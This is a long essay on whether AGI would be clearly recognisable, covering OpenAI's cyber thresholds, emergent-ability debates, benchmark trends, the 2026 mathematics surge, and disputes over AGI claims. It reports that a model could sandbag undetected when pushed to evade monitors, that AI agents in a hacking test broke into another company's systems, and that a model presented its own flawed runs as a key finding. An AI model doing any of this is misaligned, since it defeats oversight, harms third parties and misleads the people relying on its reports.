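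Tests can also underestimate a model. Better instructions or more computing might have raised its score, as extra computing did for o3. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag undetected. This isn't evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it means that a low score doesn't prove a model lacks an ability, even when the model is monitored.

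### Triggers written in advance

Yudkowsky advises against waiting for a verdict before preparing. He borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that if people knew aliens would land in thirty years, they would start preparing now. He suggests that anyone who plans to work on AI safety later should spend a few hours every six months devising the best plan they can, do some useful work on it and publish it. This advice suits research, which is useful whenever AGI arrives. It is less helpful to a company deciding when to stop a training run, because stopping is expensive and the company has to choose a moment.

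Grace suggests building an alarm. She points out that fire alarms are designed by people, who decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what to do when it rings. People don't look frightened when they write such a rule long before any fire, or when they follow it later.

AI companies have written rules of this kind for particular dangers. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under this framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

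- Without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks that exploit them.
- Given only a general goal, devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced this the next day, tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

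In OpenAI's further tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary account. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

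At that launch, Brockman left it "up to the reader" whether Astra was an AGI. The cybersecurity rating, by contrast, depended on conditions OpenAI had written beforehand, and people with quite different ideas about AGI could all examine the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, under the framework, the rating also required safeguards even for the company's own use of the model. OpenAI began to act while it was still unsure, which the students in the smoke-filled room failed to do.

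The conditions still leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's most detailed evidence concerns a browser and an operating system, and people could disagree about whether that amounts to "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a company falling behind its rivals might not. OpenAI also writes the rule, runs the tests, decides the result and can change the rule later. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

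OpenAI also reached its August conclusion after the ability existed, by testing a model that its staff were already using. It had separately paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, but in response to an accident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A threshold can trigger a response before the damage is done only if it is set low enough to leave time to act and someone tests for it often enough.

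Finally, these thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. OpenAI's framework deals with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model could learn to do most office work without reaching a Critical threshold for any of them, while a highly capable hacking program could reach one and still be far from AGI. Astra's rating also did not show how many years remained before AGI, which Yudkowsky said a real fire alarm would have to do.

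## Are capability thresholds sharp?

People who think AGI would be unmistakable mostly expect it to arrive suddenly, while Altman and Karpathy expect smooth progress. Each side can point to data, partly because three things can change suddenly: a system's underlying ability, its performance on a task, and its usefulness to the people who want the task done.

### Ability, performance and usefulness

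Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If a machine gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it finishes the whole job correctly with probability *p*^100. That is about 37% when *p* is 0.99 and about 90% when *p* is 0.999. Someone who tests single steps would see an improvement of less than one percentage point, while someone who only looks at finished jobs would see a machine that usually fails become one that usually succeeds.

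How sudden this looks depends on how fast the errors disappear. If the error rate halves every year, the figures run as follows:

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Jobs finished correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 6 | 0.125 | 88% |

The machine goes from hopeless to fairly good in about four years, gaining no more than 24 percentage points in any single year. That looks faster than the change in errors, but it is still gradual. If one new model cut errors tenfold, however, the same formula would give a sudden jump.

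A machine's usefulness depends on what happens when it fails. A firm that can't check the results might refuse to use it until it succeeds 95% of the time, then hand over the whole job at once. If checking is easy, a 37% success rate is already useful, because the firm can keep trying and will need fewer than three attempts on average. So the same machine can become useful years earlier in one job than in another.

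Real mistakes aren't independent, and a good worker corrects some of them. If a machine that gets 99% of steps right learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its errors, 99.9% of its steps end up right. That one skill would raise its success rate on every 100-step job from 37% to 90%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was behind a dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In three-digit addition, for example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply only when the model reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have predicted that the large ones would fail too.

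Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the scoring. A model got no credit for a sum unless every digit was right. When they scored GPT-3 by how far each answer was from the correct one, its arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and his colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

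If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit the figure is 59%, and at 99% it is 95%. Wei and colleagues had themselves mentioned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) makes a strong case that underlying ability often improves smoothly. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone using a model to do their accounts would have noticed a jump in how often it got sums right. That jump was misleading only to people who took it as a measure of what was happening inside the model.

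Scoring rules don't explain every sudden jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

Developers, at least, can still foresee a jump in some cases. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. Outsiders usually can't run such experiments on an unreleased model.

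### How often technologies jump

Other technologies give a rough idea of how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine raises it by 200 units five years after the previous record. That is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

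By this measure, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Many of these jumps appeared in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events clearly caused a jump of more than a century. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraphs and the first nuclear weapons (Grace, 2020).

About a third of the trends contained one of these clear jumps worth a century of progress, but the researchers had picked trends that they expected to jump, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12 and estimated that about four, possibly fewer, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

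The kind of measure also matters. Of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as its size, 11 had a jump of a century or more. Of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job, none did. Six trends is a small sample, but individual cases fit the pattern. Nuclear weapons put explosive power per kilogram about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, yet AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph was so slow that a ship was quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

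Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the record for the fastest crossing reflected all the earlier gains in speed at once. AI could produce a similar jump in a job where nobody can use it until it is reliable enough, if its speed and knowledge improve in the meantime.

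The first intercontinental missiles set a similar record in 1957. Grace also points out that people watching the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. A sharp threshold is therefore not always surprising, which weakens the link between sharpness and being caught unprepared.

AI itself had no large jumps in this data. The rating of the best chess program never got more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the default chance of a large jump quite low and finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems a reasonable starting point, though it predates the results of 2026.

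### How long it takes to pass people

AI can improve without any jump and still pass through the human range quickly if that range is narrow. According to the group's histories of particular tasks, programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman at chess and more than 30 at Go. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, programs took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

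These figures undermine the common picture of a machine going from the level of the least able humans to that of the most able almost overnight. Chess programs were mediocre for decades, so anyone following them had plenty of warning, although few people cared exactly which year a program became better than most club players.

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Litt (2026) recalls that AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers in 2023. In 2025 they matched gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By September 2026, when Litt was writing, they were resolving major open questions without help. They had covered most of the human range in about three years, and had gone from the level of the best students to that of the best professionals in little more than one.

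The crossing time has varied by more than a factor of ten. Chess programmers in the 1970s had small budgets and slow machines, whereas the progress in mathematics came from general models on which companies were spending billions. If AGI comes from similar models, three years is probably a better guide than 49, but mathematics may be unusually easy for them to learn because a computer can check the answers.

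### Two smooth curves

The best evidence for steady progress comes from measures that combine many tasks. The research group Epoch AI merges the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its September 2026 analysis, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have sped up in 2024. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was roughly five times shorter but grew at about the same rate.

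A smooth rise in the time horizon can also quickly raise the success rate on a particular job. If a model with a horizon of *h* is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, it completes a job of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). On an eight-hour job, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 6% of the time, and one with a sixteen-hour horizon succeeds 71% of the time. Going from two hours to sixteen takes three doublings, or 21 months at the rate METR found.

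This simple model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but the measured one is only about a fifth as long. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a machine. It fails some short tasks nearly every time and easily completes some long ones.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as above what the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. The surprise was modest, however. Epoch has published scores of 166 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months earlier, so Fable 5.2 scored five or eight points higher. At 14 points a year, two months should bring two or three points. Fable 5.2 was therefore about two to five months ahead of that rate, whereas AI Impacts ignored any jump of less than ten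 years' progress. Within days, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

The comparison with AI Impacts is a little unfair, because its method measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. A model would have to gain 140 points at once to get ten years ahead of the trend on Epoch's index. When the trend is this fast, a one-year leap might change a great deal and still not count.

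An index can also miss a sudden change in something it doesn't test. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They recommend monitoring several imperfect signals together, and looking for discontinuities as well as extrapolating trends.

### The surge in mathematics

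Mathematics in 2026 is the best recent example of sudden change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought such a result "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). Six weeks later, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the full Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

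Solving 32 of the top 100 problems would have taken over three decades at the old rate of less than one a year. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), using the same analysis, puts the six months' progress at about 25 years. Either figure would pass AI Impacts' ten-year test if the surge counted as one event, but it consisted of many separate results, so it looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a single jump. Several of AI Impacts' historical cases were similar. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose about fourteen times as fast after the discovery of a new superconductor in 1987 as it had before.

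The evidence suggests a much smaller change in the models' underlying ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index and 166 overall. The mathematical score was a record, but the four-point gap equals only about three months of ordinary progress, far short of 25 years. Astra may not be the model that solved the problems, however, and a benchmark of questions with known answers may be a poor guide to performance on unsolved ones.

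Smooth improvement could have caused the surge in at least two ways. A proof is a long chain of steps that a single error can ruin, like the 100-step job. Open problems also tend to be just beyond what people can do, because people have already solved the easier ones. A machine that improves steadily will be able to solve few famous problems until it reaches the level of the best mathematicians, and then it will be able to solve a great many at once.

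*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems that the company had given to the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems. Each result also took little computing, an average of three hours of ordinary use for a ChatGPT Pro user, though the result on the zeta function took more. A proof checker confirmed the argument for 42% of the results. A low success rate can still be useful in mathematics because mathematicians can discard failed proofs, whereas a lawyer who lost 94% of her cases would soon have no clients.

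There were also signs that the surge was coming. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had already made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026. Some experts still misjudged what would come next. In an earlier interview, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt said models had not really succeeded at problems that required creativity.

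Usefulness has changed much less than performance. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's 372 results, but he expected some to follow once people or AI models had understood and applied the new ideas. So AI passed a fairly sharp threshold in mathematics that any mathematician could see, but someone watching only the economy would have missed it.

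### A long band

The models that proved these theorems still make mistakes that a child would not. Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who described o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people needed expertise to know where to trust them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Mollick was still using the phrase nineteen months later for Fable 5.2.

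*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measures the lower end of this range. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

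Narayanan described this gap between capability and reliability. Someone who tries each question once will miss failures that a daily user keeps running into.

Epoch tested models on its employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but most would be suspicious of the result.

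Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tied on Epoch's general index. Models with similar general scores can therefore differ widely in how well they do a particular kind of work.

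Epoch's test is somewhat biased against AI. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch had partly automated that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that AI can do, it will fail all the remaining ones until shortly before it can do them all. But the removal also shows, on a small scale, how AI can suddenly become useful. A person had to fix each chart that wasn't good enough, and once most of them were, Epoch automated part of the work.

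Because AI's abilities are so uneven, they reach the human level at very different times. Machines passed the best chess players in the late 1990s, the best Go players around 2016, and mathematicians at finding proofs in 2026. They have yet to match an Epoch employee at the tasks in Epoch's test. AI has been overtaking people one ability at a time for almost thirty years. Each crossing may be fairly sharp, but the crossings are spread over a long period, and AGI could fall at many points within it, depending on how many abilities a definition requires.

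### The last gap

A long band can still end abruptly. Suppose a job needs ten abilities, and the worker must use all of them without a serious mistake. A machine that succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them and 10% of the time at the tenth completes the job about 9% of the time. Raising the tenth to 99% raises that figure to about 90%. In Patel's example of a worker who does the last 1% of a job, one small improvement similarly had a decisive effect on the worker.

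Whether there is a single threshold across the whole economy depends on whether machines lack the same ability for most jobs. If nearly all jobs require a machine that can learn from experience, for instance, one breakthrough in learning could make thousands of them automatable at once. If machines need better judgement to do accountants' jobs, better hands to do nurses' jobs and better eyesight to do designers' jobs, they will become able to do these jobs at different times, and nobody will see a single threshold.

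The evidence is mixed. Visual perception caused almost three-quarters of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a single advance in perception might remove most of them. Extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text, so that advance would probably have to come from something other than more reasoning. In Epoch's test, by contrast, models failed in several ways. They reused old ideas, settled for their first attempt, struggled to pick out the main findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. Some of these failures may share a cause, such as poor judgement of quality, but nobody has shown that they do.

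All-or-nothing scores can start to rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. At its release, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 4.8. If a project is a chain of equally difficult steps, cutting the error rate per step by about half would be enough to produce this sixfold rise. Another halving would take the score to about 40%, and one more to about 63%.

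Real projects aren't so uniform, and some may need an ability that the agents lack completely, in which case the score would level off. Even a very high score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. A real designer spends much of their time working out what the client wants.

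### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

Of the abilities machines still lack, AI research would matter most to the intelligence explosion argument. Once machines could do all of it, the trends might change, and the earlier curves would be a poor guide to what followed. Two reports from autumn 2026 disagree about whether this has started.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

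The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different view in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published the following month. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had improved twice as fast as before is consistent with this.

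The two reports could both be right, since one company may use AI better than another and Google measured only its own progress. But Google's position isn't entirely clear. In an interview published at the end of November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been using the term loosely for any help from AI, or the company's view may have changed within weeks.

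Public scores can't yet show whether AI has doubled the speed of research across the industry. If it had, Epoch's index should have risen by about five points between the releases of Astra and Fable 5.2, instead of the two or three expected without a doubling. It rose by five or eight, which fits a doubling, but one unusually good model, or one that used much more computing power, could also explain the rise. A doubling that lasted a year would be much easier to see, because it would add about 14 extra points.

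Faster research would also make any threshold sharper without producing a jump. If research went ten times as fast, gaps that would have closed over a decade would close within a year, and people might remember that year as the moment AGI arrived.

Developers are much better placed than outsiders to see such a change coming, because they know how many experiments their models run, how often a person has to step in, and how much computing each improvement needs. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and suggest that people reconsider their longer forecasts if AI systems come to do more than half of that research. They add that companies may be reluctant to share these figures because of competition and the regulation that might follow, and that outsiders who tried to infer them from indirect signs would do far worse.

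## What people said when they thought they had seen it

If the agreement claim is right, competent observers who see the same evidence will reach the same verdict. Since 2023, several people have announced that a real system was AGI, or nearly so, and others who looked at the same system have disagreed. Longer use may settle disputes about what a machine can do, but people may still disagree about what to call it.

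### Sparks in GPT-4

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had tested an early version of the model on tasks they thought were probably new to it, such as proving in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes and writing code to draw a unicorn. They concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI.

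Bubeck and his colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, who counted planning and learning from experience as parts of it. They said GPT-4 was poor at planning and could not learn from experience, so they called it incomplete. They also admitted that their method was somewhat subjective and informal.

Critics mostly attacked the evidence. Outsiders could not try the version Microsoft had used, and they could not check that the tasks were new to the model because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

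People disagreed less about GPT-4's abilities than they seemed to. Later that year, Google DeepMind researchers rated the ChatGPT of the time "Emerging" on their scale of AGI. It is hard to say how an emerging AGI differs from an early and incomplete one, or how either differs from a system that is not yet AGI.

### The first computer and the first AGI

In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, went further in an essay for the magazine Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the leading language models already had the most important part of AGI, generality. These models could discuss almost any topic in many languages and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had trained them to do. The models made many mistakes, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought later models would correct these without being a different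 kind of system.

In their 2023 essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared that year's most advanced AI models with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the models of 2023 as the first examples of AGI.

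The comparison with computers is weaker than it seems, because "general-purpose" has an exact meaning for computers and nobody has found a similar property for intelligence. Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine could carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Even so, historians still argue about which computer came first, because the answer depends on whether a computer must be electronic, programmable or fully general. In 1973 a US court struck down the ENIAC patent, partly because of an earlier machine by the physicist John Atanasoff.

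### Passing Turing's test

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test much as Turing described it. Students and online workers each held two five-minute conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, then chose which one they thought was human. The machines were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

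Without the character, GPT-4.5's figure fell to 36%. The instructions to play it had changed the model's manner but not its ability to reason. GPT-4o, which had no character to play, scored 21%, slightly less than ELIZA, though nobody thinks ELIZA was more intelligent.

Jones and Bergen had already seen signs of this in a simpler version of the Turing test, where each judge talked to only one partner. In their 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and real people were human 67% of the time. The judges' reasons had more to do with style and emotional tone than with intelligence as people usually understand it.

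The 2025 result therefore changed few minds about AGI. Mitchell, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, thought the test revealed more about human assumptions than about intelligence. Bergen told PsyPost that "the real issue isn't raw brainpower", since AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.

This is awkward for the recognition view. Turing's test makes human judgement the criterion, and the judges gave a clear verdict, but most experts concluded that the judges had been recognising the wrong thing.

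### Moving the bar

People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which researchers call the *AI effect*. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described critics who responded to each success by saying that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Anyone who used the word that way could never recognise an AGI, because each task would stop counting as soon as a machine could do it.

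Sceptics make the opposite accusation, that people who announce AGI have weakened the definition until an existing machine meets it. Each side accuses the other of changing the standard after seeing the machine.

Sometimes people are right to change their standard. They learned from chess that a machine can play brilliantly without any broader ability, and Jones and Bergen's results are a good reason to think a machine can also manage five minutes of small talk without it. A change is more suspicious when the only objection to the old standard is that a machine has met it, or has failed to. One way to check is to look at what someone wrote beforehand.

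### "And I've seen it"

On 16 April 2025, about two weeks after Jones and Bergen released their results, OpenAI released o3. Cowen applied the recognition criterion to it literally. On Marginal Revolution he dismissed benchmarks as "blah blah blah", borrowed Stewart's phrase about pornography and added, "And I've seen it." He invited readers to put questions to o3 and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

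The answer to that question depends on how the machine compares with the reader's expectations, which differ from person to person. Someone who expected AGI to be a slightly better search engine would say yes, while someone who had read I. J. Good on ultraintelligent machines would say no.

Cowen, who thought he had seen AGI arrive, also rejected the idea that it would be too important to miss. He wrote that it was "not much of a social event per se", that people would take a long time to learn to use it, and that he did not expect share or bond prices to move much.

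The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Much of the reply is personal abuse, but it contains two good objections. Cowen had not discussed any existing definition of AGI, such as the ability to do any cognitive task a human can. He had also not explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not. A recognition criterion doesn't require such an explanation, which is one reason it is hard to argue with.

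Marcus also had evidence of o3's mistakes. Colin Fraser, a persistent critic of language models, had found that it added fairly large whole numbers correctly only about 87% of the time, whereas ordinary software never gets them wrong. The research company Transluce had published many examples of o3 making things up.

Mollick's phrase "jagged AGI" came from the same week. Marcus took it as an admission that o3 was not really AGI, but it could equally mean that o3 was an AGI with uneven abilities. Mollick and Marcus agreed that o3 was superb at some tasks and unreliable at others, but they disagreed on what to call it.

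### A case with reasons

In February 2026 Nature published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues in computer science, linguistics and data science. Its title asks whether AI already has human-level intelligence and answers that "the evidence is clear". The four had spent a year discussing the question, according to an article by Erika Johnson of the University of California.

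They start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then argue that critics demand too much of machines. A general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, think as humans do or surpass them, since no individual person does all of this. They sort the evidence into three levels:

- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an ordinary conversation.
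- At the expert level, it can win gold medals at olympiads and solve doctoral problems in several fields.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They thought the best models had reached the first two levels. They argued that we should credit the models with general intelligence because we credit other people with it on weaker evidence.

Chen and his colleagues give a careful version of the recognition view. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". Their examples are humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Nobody disputes these examples, but they don't settle which group a language model belongs to, because it resembles a human in some ways and a calculator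 in others.

Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, raised several objections. Daniel Story thought the definition had shifted. Chen and his colleagues begin with what humans can do, but accuse critics of a bias towards humans when they say that intelligence needs a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if it could only talk to us by radio. Story replied that such an alien might be intelligent without being able to do almost everything a human can.

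The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against inferring intelligence from behaviour. An enormous table that listed a good reply to every possible message could hold a perfect conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin compared judging other people's intelligence to recognising fruit in a grocery shop. A glance is usually enough, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit.

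Maudlin used the look-up table only to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, and a language model is not a look-up table. His point about fruit is more useful here, because it explains how the same conversation can be strong evidence of general ability in a person and weaker evidence in a machine that engineers have trained on human conversation.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accused Chen and his colleagues of redefining AGI. They said that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that test scores can't establish it. In one study they cited, people and language models often gave news sources matching reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models answered confidently.

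That is a difference in behaviour, so better models might remove it. But Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes, and that the process is what matters. Someone who holds that view could watch a machine do everything a person does and still not call it an AGI. Chen and his colleagues would call it one, so the two groups could disagree about AGI even if they agreed about every test result.

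### "The AGI era"

The most widely publicised dispute began on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman thought "we're there" but left others to decide for themselves. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model.

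Brockman was predicting that people would agree later, so he could be right even if almost nobody agrees now. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about education, compares this with the first smartphone, which began an era although it couldn't do most of what phones do today. Bauschard settled on the term "proto-AGI".

OpenAI's leaders gave different messages about AGI. Altman had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was very poorly defined. OpenAI announced Astra on its official account with a list of benchmark results and didn't use the term AGI.

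Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He had already declared this in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he used a testable definition, the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang's September post did not mention that definition. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was hypothetical until somebody saw one.

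On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published a comparison of Astra with proposed tests for AGI. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The proposed tests range from Turing's imitation game to having a robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

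Astra did very well on some of the newer tests, scoring 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. But nobody had given Astra several of the older proposed tests, so for Turing's test the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

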